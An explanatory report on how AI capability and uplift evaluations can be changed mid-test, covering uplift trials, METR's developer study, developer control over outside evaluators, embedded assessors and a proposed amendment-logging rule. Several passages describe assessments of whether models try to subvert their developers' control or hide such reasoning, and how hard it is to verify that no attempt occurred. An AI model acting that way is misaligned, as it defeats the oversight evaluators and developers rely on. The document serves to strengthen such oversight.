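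Other measures suggested some benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled analysis is a reasonable way to learn more from the data, but it carries less weight than the registered comparison.

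Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence from such a trial should be. The 33 guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, stricter than the usual 0.05, to avoid false positives. Vaccaro and colleagues think that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false positive, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. Before claiming that a model is safe, researchers should also show that any effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

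When the aim is to rule out uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument. A stricter p-value threshold makes uplift harder to detect, so a developer that treated every non-significant result as reassuring would clear dangerous models more often. The stricter threshold makes more sense for someone claiming that a model provides uplift.

Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, question whether such studies should seek a single yes-or-no answer. After a small pilot, they recommended measures that help explain how AI changes what people do. For instance, they noticed that the AI confused volunteers by inventing details about the laboratory equipment, which a count of successes would have missed. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a yes or a no, and if it chooses the descriptions after the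 trial, it can easily reach the answer it prefers. It could fix one main outcome before the trial and collect the descriptions as well.

The participants' skill with AI is also part of the protocol, because they are the ones eliciting the model's capabilities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet, but the models often did better alone than when novices used them. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of AI training, but 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Most of the experts whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants in safety studies should have AI training or experience. Doubling the training halfway through a trial could raise the measured uplift even if the model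 stayed the same.

### Changing models, dropouts and leaks

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One, who was working on a cybersecurity study, had begun to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" after an update and could no longer get the earlier version.

The damage from updating a model during a study depends on who receives the update. If everyone in the AI group gets it at the same time, the comparison with the control group can stay fair, but the study measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, the researchers can't be sure what they are comparing. Hong and colleagues let participants use new models from the three companies as they came out, so GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. That suits a study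 of how much the best available models help novices. A developer that wants to evaluate one release candidate should use a saved copy of it throughout.

How dropouts are counted can also change the result. In the Boston trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks. In that analysis, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). Among only those who attended enough sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Researchers who chose between these analyses after seeing the results could decide whether the difference was statistically significant.

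The study lost nearly equal numbers from each group, 13 people with models and 12 without. If struggling participants gave up more often when they had no model, the remaining control group would be unusually capable, and an analysis of only those who stayed would understate the model's effect.

The control group may also get hold of AI, which is much easier to obtain than an experimental drug. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 30% with one. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses a model, its success rate rises to 15%, so the measured uplift falls from three times to two and the model looks safer than it is.

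Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops they supplied and on the network. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Self-reports may miss some cheating, so some experts in the paper by Paskov and colleagues suggest letting participants admit to it without penalty after the study.

### METR's productivity experiment

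In METR's experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers, the problem was instead that people no longer wanted to be in the control condition. The experiment is a productivity study, not a dangerous capability evaluation, although METR is interested in productivity partly because it affects how fast AI research can go.

In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers chose and submitted their own tasks, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. METR (2026) announced in February that the new data were unreliable.

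Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Random assignment can't correct for either problem, because it applies only to tasks that developers submit.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, six take 9 hours and four take 4 hours, so AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 70, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving falls to 10%.

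METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people further. The pay, the mix of developers and the AI tools all changed between the two experiments, so the difference in results can't be attributed to better AI alone. Paying a random half of the developers the old rate would have shown how much the pay mattered.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks for which METR had banned AI use, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

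The original developers who returned took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates of the speedup are probably too low, but it considers the data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a 20% speedup, using assumptions deliberately chosen to produce a high estimate.

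In February, METR listed several options for a new design but hadn't settled on one. More people might agree to work without AI if the experiments were shorter and paid more. Giving everyone set tasks would stop developers from withholding the ones where AI helps most, but would be less realistic than letting them choose their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce the withholding problem, but it would make recruitment harder and an effect harder to detect.

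Another option was to ask people. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR gives reasons to suspect these figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew developers had misjudged AI's effect before, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The survey also can't show whether the experiments' estimates were too low, because it asked about the value of people's work, while the experiments measured the time per task.

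## Who controls the protocol when outsiders run or review the tests?

The developer has most of the control over the protocol. Outside evaluators often write their own tasks and scoring rules, but the developer decides which version of the model they get, how long they have it and what they can publish. A developer can change the result by changing those conditions, even if the tasks stay the same.

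### Changing a test without changing its tasks

OpenAI normally gives outside testers models that it intends to release or considers ready for production, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It has also given organisations testing cybersecurity and biology access to models both with and without safety mitigations. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning.

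An evaluator usually has to rely on the developer's account of how the supplied version compares with the one the public will get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change significantly in the four weeks before release, while the evaluator is still testing an earlier copy.

Filters are harder to notice than a new model version. In June 2026, the researcher Sayash Kapoor complained that undisclosed safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 left evaluators unable to tell whether the model had failed a task or been blocked. In the earlier 50-task example, a single run has a 16% chance of wrongly clearing a model whose true success rate is 25%. If a hidden filter blocks ten of the tasks, regardless of their difficulty, the evaluator sees only a lower score, and the chance of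 wrongly clearing the model rises to 44%.

Testing with the filters off solves this, and AISI did so for its cyber range. If the developer won't allow that, a list of the blocked requests would at least let the evaluator exclude those ten tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report how many attempts were affected by refusals, which they can't do reliably if a block looks like an ordinary wrong answer.

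Time limits can prevent useful amendments. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with so little time can run their existing tests but, according to Charnock and colleagues, usually can't adapt them or rerun the ones that failed. If an evaluator discovers a broken task on the fourth day of five, the developer's release schedule in effect prevents the evaluator from fixing it.

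The computing budget also affects the score. OpenAI cites an AISI cyber range test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A developer that limits how fast outsiders can query the model, or how much free use they get, could therefore lower the score.

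Developers also influence outside tests through the advice they give. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI also asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex. This advice is sensible, but if OpenAI improved its guide between the tests of two models, some of the second model's apparent improvement over the first could come from the guide. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report any such change in their setup.

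### Who approves what outsiders publish

The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required testers to get its written approval before publishing. The contract's terms were confidential, as were results from unreleased models, including individual unreleased snapshots. If a tester got a worrying result from one snapshot and OpenAI released a later one, the tester would need permission to publish that result, even though it might be the better evidence of what the model can do.

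OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each of the several companies covered, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

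A company needs some control over what outside evaluators publish, since a report might reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. But readers of an approved report can't tell how much is missing unless the evaluator is free to say so.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose a common scale for evaluators to state briefly what they had to work with. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

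| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Query it, read its reasoning, use versions without refusal training, turn filters on and off | Outline of the training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Train it further, see the probabilities it gave to possible words, see how filters responded | Detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
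| AL3 | Examine and alter its internal workings | Full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They consider AL1 the minimum under the EU code, though they acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation, and they think companies could provide AL2 now. By their reading, the week that outsiders had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not meet the lowest level.

The scale describes access at one moment better than it describes changes in access. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators need stable access to the same model to repeat a test, but none of the three levels commits the developer to telling them when the model or its filters change. A developer could provide AL2 access, tighten a filter partway through the evaluation and still describe the evaluation as AL2.

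### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo says such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

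On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings) as its first four embedded assessors. Their first assessments mainly concern alignment and safeguards, not biological or cyber capability, but the terms of the arrangement show how a developer and an outsider can divide control of a test.

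| Assessor | Subject | What it will publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, using the models' internals | Findings as the work progresses; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a possible second test of its monitoring | Not specified in the announced scope |
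| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | One report |

OpenAI and METR negotiate the scope of METR's work, and OpenAI controls its outer limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it goes, but only within the selected training run and the agreed access. METR can therefore change its own protocol freely unless the change requires something new from OpenAI.

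Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A refusal can still weaken the assessment, but it will be public. The published terms don't mention whether OpenAI can withdraw access it has already granted.

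If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the dispute with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can also go to the committee directly. No outside arbitrator takes part, although the committee is more independent of the product teams than the executives are.

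Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board committee receives the full version, but the public version will leave out even the most alarming behaviour if it appears in an internal model.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

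Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that the team ran a test three times and reported only the last result. An outsider would struggle to find this in the files. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and the logs were incomplete, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and that this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer said.

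### Does the programme match the promise?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". The programme doesn't provide that access, as Transluce says in its announcement.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

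OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but calls it a retreat from Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work for OpenAI than independent assessment, which fits the stated audience for that part. OpenAI says the programme fulfils commitments it made under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

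The critics are right that OpenAI promised more than it has delivered, and the missing access matters particularly for finding protocol changes. A decision to drop a task or rerun a test may appear only in a chat message, so an assessor who sees only the final code and the approved documents could miss it. But assessors with access to old transcripts and unreleased snapshots can check far more than a tester who has only the finished model, and they can report publicly some of the access OpenAI refused them.

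*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter published on September 18 and signed by more than 100 people, proposes a stricter standard. It calls for evaluators to have access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees. It would limit redactions to a short list of purposes, such as security and customers' privacy, whereas OpenAI's agreement with Transluce covers non-public information in general. The letter also asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for choosing "reasonable evaluation methods". Without that protection, an evaluator who wanted to make a test harder halfway through might worry that the company would not invite them back.

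### Apollo's proposal to test specific claims

If the methods of an outside assessment are going to change, what it tests needs to stay fixed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. OpenAI accepts a similar idea. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that can be tested with evidence and that states its conditions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately.

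Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. Someone would detect any reasoning aimed at subversion.

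This approach lets an evaluator replace a weak test halfway through without changing the question. It also makes clear which evidence would count against the developer. For example, a single confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the third claim.

Verifying that claim is much harder. If Apollo checked 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A company with a million sessions could have had up to about 1,000 attempts, even if Apollo recognised every attempt it saw. A fair report would give that limit instead of calling the claim verified.

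The wording of a claim can also change. Apollo's October version says that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but the description of the OpenAI pilot that Mowshowitz quotes says it "would be detectable". The second claim is easier to satisfy, because reasoning can be detectable even if nobody is looking for it. The difference may only be loose wording, but an evaluator should still record the exact claim before testing starts and treat any later rewording as a change to the protocol.

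Developers could make claims of this kind about dangerous capabilities too. An evaluator could check a claim that no snapshot solved more than 9 of the 50 tasks in any run with the filters off, whereas "the model is safe" is too vague to test. The specific claim covers the discarded runs as well as the reported one, so checking it would expose a developer that had kept only the lowest score.

### What staff can tell an evaluator

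Employees often know about changes that never reach the official record, so an assessment depends partly on what they feel free to say. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

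Outsiders can't tell which account is right. In both accounts, though, OpenAI and three of its safety researchers disagreed about how staff should handle sensitive information, and the disagreement with Korbak involved an outside evaluator. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who are unsure of the rules will probably say less than the rules allow.

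OpenAI's list of approved contacts could help with this, because people on it know they can talk. It does little for someone who isn't on the list and has noticed that colleagues changed a test, because that person can't discuss anything substantive with Apollo without the company finding out.

### Could an outside body approve amendments?

OpenAI has let outsiders influence a protocol before it was final. The protocol tested how dangerous gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, could become if someone retrained it for harm. Outside assessors reviewed the methods over several weeks and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some, recorded which ones, and gave its reasons for rejecting the others.

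This was only advice, but a body with the right to approve changes could work in much the same way. It would need little access to the model, because a bridging run needs only a saved copy with the filters off, which AL1 already provides. It would need much more information, because it would have to read the original plan and the transcripts to confirm that a task reported as broken was broken. Full transcripts are part of AL3. The person who rules on the amendment shouldn't see the score, although a colleague may have to. A clinical trial's monitoring committee does see the results, but an evaluation team has usually seen them already, so the approver would be the one kept blind.

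The body would also have to answer within days, so it would need people who already knew the tests and had clearance to see them. A six-week visit wouldn't be enough for a company that tests models all year. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments in which evaluators have the same access as the developer's staff who do similar work, on terms agreed in advance to protect the evaluators' independence. GovAI, which published the paper, also wants detailed public reports at least quarterly. Those reports, like Anthropic's yearly outside review, would come too late to stop a bad amendment, but evaluators who were there continuously could decide quickly.

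Independence is harder to arrange than access. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who work on its premises and decides whom to invite next. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Apollo Research generally asks for a market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), but it refuses any payment that depends on the outcome and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company. Either policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still worry that it will lose the next assignment after a refusal. A fixed term and funding that continues after an unwelcome decision would protect its independence better.

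The body that approves changes to the protocol shouldn't also help run the tests. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outside parties that apply their own methods from those that add to a developer's capacity for internal testing. If an organisation in the second group also approved changes, it would be approving changes to its own work.

With those conditions, an outside body could reasonably approve the few changes that might reverse a conclusion, such as a new pass mark or a decision to discard results. There are too few qualified evaluators for it to review every prompt. It would also need some power to back up a refusal. If no law provided that power, the contract would have to, through a right to publish the refusal or take it to the board. Transluce has limited rights of this kind over access and redactions, but under its published terms it has no vote on changes to the tests it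 is reviewing.

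## What should a lab's amendment rule contain?

A lab's amendment rule should let staff repair a broken test within hours, but stop them from quietly making a dangerous model look safe. Published proposals for AI evaluations cover how to write a plan and how to report changes to it, but rarely who must approve a change once testing has begun.

### What others have proposed

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers the most complete procedure. Evaluators set their goals, choose their methods and write a plan, then file it in a time-stamped repository before they collect data. They can keep the plan private or share it with a review board. They document all changes that result from pilot tests and explain any deviations from the plan in their final report. Nobody has to approve a deviation, which Carro and colleagues call "completely acceptable" if the evaluators can explain it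 clearly. The paper doesn't cover in detail how a company should use the results to decide on a release, so it has no rule for changing a pass mark.

Carro and colleagues think their procedure is most valuable when a result will serve as evidence in a high-stakes decision, but poorly suited to very short timelines. A dangerous capability evaluation just before a release often involves both a high-stakes decision and a very short timeline.

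According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's testers deal with the time pressure by writing, reviewing and approving their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work on the model. The institute describes no step for approving later changes.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, has an amendment rule. A committee approves any update to the company's practices at least two weeks before the company adopts it, and the company keeps a public changelog with links to old versions. The template doesn't mention tests already under way, and a two-week wait would be too long for most of them. The Frontier Model Forum says assessing a model near a threshold can take from a few days to a couple of weeks.

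*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard record for published results. It leaves mid-run changes to preregistration systems, because evaluators would be slow to adopt a form that asked for facts nobody publishes. The paper's survey of 101,843 results suggests that evaluators now publish little. In that survey, 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run.

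| Proposal | Plan on record before testing | Approval of later changes | Record of later changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carro and colleagues | Yes, public or private | Not required | Final report explains deviations |
| AI Security Institute | Yes, approved before testers start on the model | None described | None described |
| METR | Tests and pass marks in a published policy | Committee, two weeks ahead | Public changelog |
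| Frontier Model Forum | Optional | Optional reviewers of methods | None described |
| Reuel and colleagues | Left to preregistration | None described | Left to preregistration |

A workable amendment rule has to allow repairs, because evaluations contain too many mistakes for a lab to forbid all changes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require researchers to share their data and code. The rule also has to limit who can decide what counts as a repair.

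### Put the plan on record

Before the first scored attempt, the team should write down every part of the protocol and deposit a time-stamped copy outside the company. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a study of how AI systems generalise, deposited its protocol, code inventory and decision rules before the experiment, and an outside archive, Software Heritage, kept snapshots.

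A developer with secret tasks could deposit a digital fingerprint of the plan instead. This is a short string, computed from the file, that changes if anyone edits the file. An outside reviewer who later receives the plan can check it against the fingerprint. The developer should also number its fingerprints in a single public series, so that it can't deposit fingerprints of three plans and reveal only the convenient one. None of the proposals above includes a numbered series.

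The plan shouldn't specify every prompt in advance. The AI Security Institute preregisters its guidelines for elicitation but leaves out the final prompts, tools and settings, which testers can work out only once they have the model. A developer can do the same if it also states a minimum amount of elicitation work, such as 40 hours of tuning on tasks kept separate from the final test.

The plan should name the person who approves changes and a deputy. *Frontier Lag* discloses that one of its two coders did a job that the registered plan had given to an independent third reviewer. A lab in the last week before a release may also struggle to find someone independent, so it is better to agree on a substitute beforehand.

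### Sort changes by what they could do

Changes fall into three tiers. A clerical change, such as renaming a results folder, can't affect what the model sees, what it can do or how it is graded. A substantive change, such as giving the model a web browser or repairing a grading script, could affect a score. A decision-changing amendment alters how scores lead to a conclusion, by changing the pass mark, the exclusions, the stopping rule or which results count.

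The tiers resemble the patch, minor and major version numbers that the International Network recommends, but an edit's size doesn't determine its tier. In the earlier 50-task example, a team could change one number in one file so that the highest score that rules out the danger is 10 instead of 9. A model with a true success rate of 25% would then have a 26% chance of being wrongly cleared, up from 16%.

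If the team can't agree on a tier, the change should go into the higher one. A substantive change should also move up a tier if the old and new versions turn out to lead to different conclusions. This way of sorting changes is new, although the EU's test for changes to clinical trials also depends on how a change could affect the data.

### Treat the two directions differently

The rule should require approval for any change that could make a model look safer. If nobody can tell how a change will affect the result, the team should treat it as needing approval. A change that can only make the model look more dangerous should only need to be recorded.

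The rule should let staff add tests without getting approval for each one, because missing a dangerous capability is usually worse than a false alarm and the developer already has a commercial reason to find nothing. Staff also need to be able to add tests quickly when the existing ones fall short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, during which staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations before restoring limited use. Requiring approval for each new test would only have delayed that work.

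| Tier | Can only make the model look more dangerous | Could make it look safer, or nobody can tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clerical | Does not apply | Does not apply; software keeps the record |
| Substantive | Record it and start | Approver signs before the new result replaces the old one |
| Decision-changing | Record it and tell the people who judge the result | Approver and an outside body sign before the new result replaces the old one |

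No existing proposal states this principle as a policy, but some practices are consistent with it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that recommends separate tuning tasks, distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how evaluators judge them. It says evaluators should always judge every model by the same criteria, but can use different prompts for different models if they want to know the most each model can do.

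Adding elicitation is safe only if the earlier results still count, with the highest score taken as the final result. Discarding a higher score from an old prompt makes the model look safer, so a team needs approval to do it, even if it describes the change as better elicitation.

Raising a score can make a new model look safer if the developer clears new models for scoring below an older one. This happens when the team writes better prompts for the older model alone, which raises only that model's score. The rule should therefore depend on whether a change could make the new model look safer or more dangerous, even when the change raises a score.

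Some changes that need approval are good and should get it easily. Removing tasks whose answers have leaked will usually lower the score, and the approver should allow it after seeing evidence of the leak. If the team changes a grading script, it should regrade every saved answer, including those from the older models in the comparison. This takes little work because no model has to attempt a task again.

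### Choose an approver who hasn't seen the scores

The approver should work outside both the evaluation team and the team that built the model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers use dedicated methodology reviewers for certain deployments. These reviewers check the methods, challenge assumptions and look for cases where another approach would lead to a different conclusion. A lab could give them the power to refuse a protocol change.

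The reviewer should decide from a written request that leaves out the scores. The statisticians in the remdesivir trial could credibly change its main outcome because they had not seen the results. The request should explain the fault and show that the team looked for it in the tasks the model solved as well as the ones it failed. The reviewer can approve the change if the reason for it would be equally good whatever the model had scored.

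An amendment log needs to record who had seen which results before each change, because blinding can fail by accident. Under the plan for *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, nobody was to see any results until all 60 were in, but the software evaluated each model as soon as its training finished. The team had therefore inspected outcomes before it corrected a figure in a data file from 1,224 to 2,448. The correction didn't change the recorded results, and the paper gives the true order of events.

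The team can run a different version of the test at any time without approval, as long as it keeps the original results. It needs approval only to replace the original result with the new one. This part of the rule is also new, and it means that a slow reviewer can delay a reassuring conclusion but not the testing.

If the reviewer refuses, the original result stands. The team can still publish the other result, with the refusal next to it.

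### Let people act at once in an emergency

Staff should be able to change anything immediately, without waiting for a signature, to protect people or computer systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its sandboxing (the isolation of test environments), network access and permissions after the Hugging Face break-in.

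But such a change could also alter the protocol of every evaluation running at the time. A model that loses its network connection after task 30 may do worse on the last 20 tasks, and so look safer. The team should log the change the same day and keep the results from before and after it separate. Within two working days, the reviewer should decide whether the team can combine them. If it can't, the team has to repeat the later tasks in a safe environment that gives the model equivalent tools, or report that it couldn't complete the test.

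The exception comes from clinical trials, which also limit it to preventing harm. A team that discovers a misleading question should use the ordinary procedure. The two-day limit and the separation of results are additions for AI evaluations.

### Report both results and publish the log

The developer should report the results under the original and new protocols side by side. If it can't, because the original tasks were broken or the software no longer runs, it should do a bridging run when its conclusion depends on comparing old scores with new ones. If the conclusion doesn't depend on that comparison, the developer should say that the scores aren't comparable.

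A lab should record in its amendment log whether each change made the protocol stricter or looser, and it should keep the old versions on file, because the log is much less useful without them. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, reproduces the changelog of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the company's legal counterpart to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In March 2026, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories of risk "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The entry doesn't show whether the tiers became stricter. When the researchers collected the documents, the portal that hosted the framework no longer had the versions before July's, so readers there couldn't compare the wording.

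Important entries can also be hard to find in a long log. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) records 147 amendments to a registered study of evaluation methods, with a verification record for each. It discloses the amendments that affected a hypothesis at the point where it uses that hypothesis. Similarly, a system card could print decision-changing amendments next to the score and put the rest in an appendix.

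The developer can withhold details that could help an attacker but should still publish every entry's number, tier, direction and effect on the conclusion. Readers could then spot a missing entry from the gap in the numbering.

### A fault after 30 tasks

In this invented example, a lab applies the rule to a cyber evaluation with 50 tasks and the earlier mark of 9. After 30 tasks, an engineer discovers that the sandbox never started a database that six of those tasks need, so no model could have solved them. The engineer checks all 50 tasks and finds the fault in only those six. So far, the model has solved 5 of the other 24.

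The team could drop the six tasks, repair and rerun them, or start again with all 50. The table shows how often each choice would lead to an error if the team made it without regard to the score. It covers the earlier models with true success rates of 25% and 15%, but here those rates apply only to working tasks.

| Response | Extra attempts | Wrongly clears the 25% model | False alarm for the 15% model |
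| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the fault alone, or drop the six and keep the mark at 9 | 0 | 31% | 11% |
| Drop the six and lower the mark to 8 | 0 | 19% | 21% |
| Drop the six and lower the mark to 7 | 0 | 11% | 34% |
| Repair and rerun the six | 6 | 16% | 21% |
| Rerun all 50 | 30 | 16% | 21% |

Dropping the tasks requires someone to choose a new mark halfway through the test, even though it looks like the simplest option. Reducing the mark of 9 in proportion gives 7.92, and rounding down to 7 instead of up to 8 changes both error rates considerably. The test would also have no tasks that need the database, which may matter if real attackers would target databases.

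Rerunning everything has the same error rates as repairing the six tasks and takes five times as many extra attempts. It also throws away 24 sound results and gives a team that disliked them a chance to get different ones. A full rerun would make sense if the fault might have affected other tasks, for example by slowing the whole network. In that case, the team would need approval to set aside the five successes.

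Repairing the six broken tasks is the best choice. The original result already counts them as failures, so rerunning them can raise the score but not lower it, and the team can start as soon as it has recorded the change. In the rest of the evaluation, the model solves 4 of the last 20 tasks and 2 of the six repaired ones. Its score is 9 out of 50 under the original protocol, which would rule out the capability, and 11 with the repaired tasks, which would not.

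Because the repair reverses the conclusion, it moves into the decision-changing tier, and its log entry appears next to the score. Most of the entry's fields come from Willroth and Atherton's template. The tier, the direction, the signatures and the note on who had seen the scores are additions.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Number and time | Amendment 7, day 4, 14:10 |
| Part of the protocol | Tools (sandbox) |
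| Tier | Substantive on day 4; decision-changing from day 6 |
| Direction | Can only make the model look more dangerous |
| Original wording | "The sandbox provides every service listed in the task file." |
| Reason | The database did not start, so nobody could solve tasks 3, 8, 11, 19, 22 and 27. |
| Change | We repaired the start-up script and reran those six tasks once each, with the same prompts and limits. |
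| Search for the same fault | The engineer checked all 50 tasks, including the five that the model had solved. |
| Who had seen scores | The engineer and the evaluation lead had seen the first 30. The reviewer had seen none. |
| Result under the original protocol | 9 of 50: capability ruled out |
| Result after the change | 11 of 50: capability not ruled out |
| Withheld from the public version | Task descriptions and the name of the database |
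| Signed | Engineer and evaluation lead, day 4, before the rerun; methodology reviewer, day 6, after checking the fault without seeing scores |

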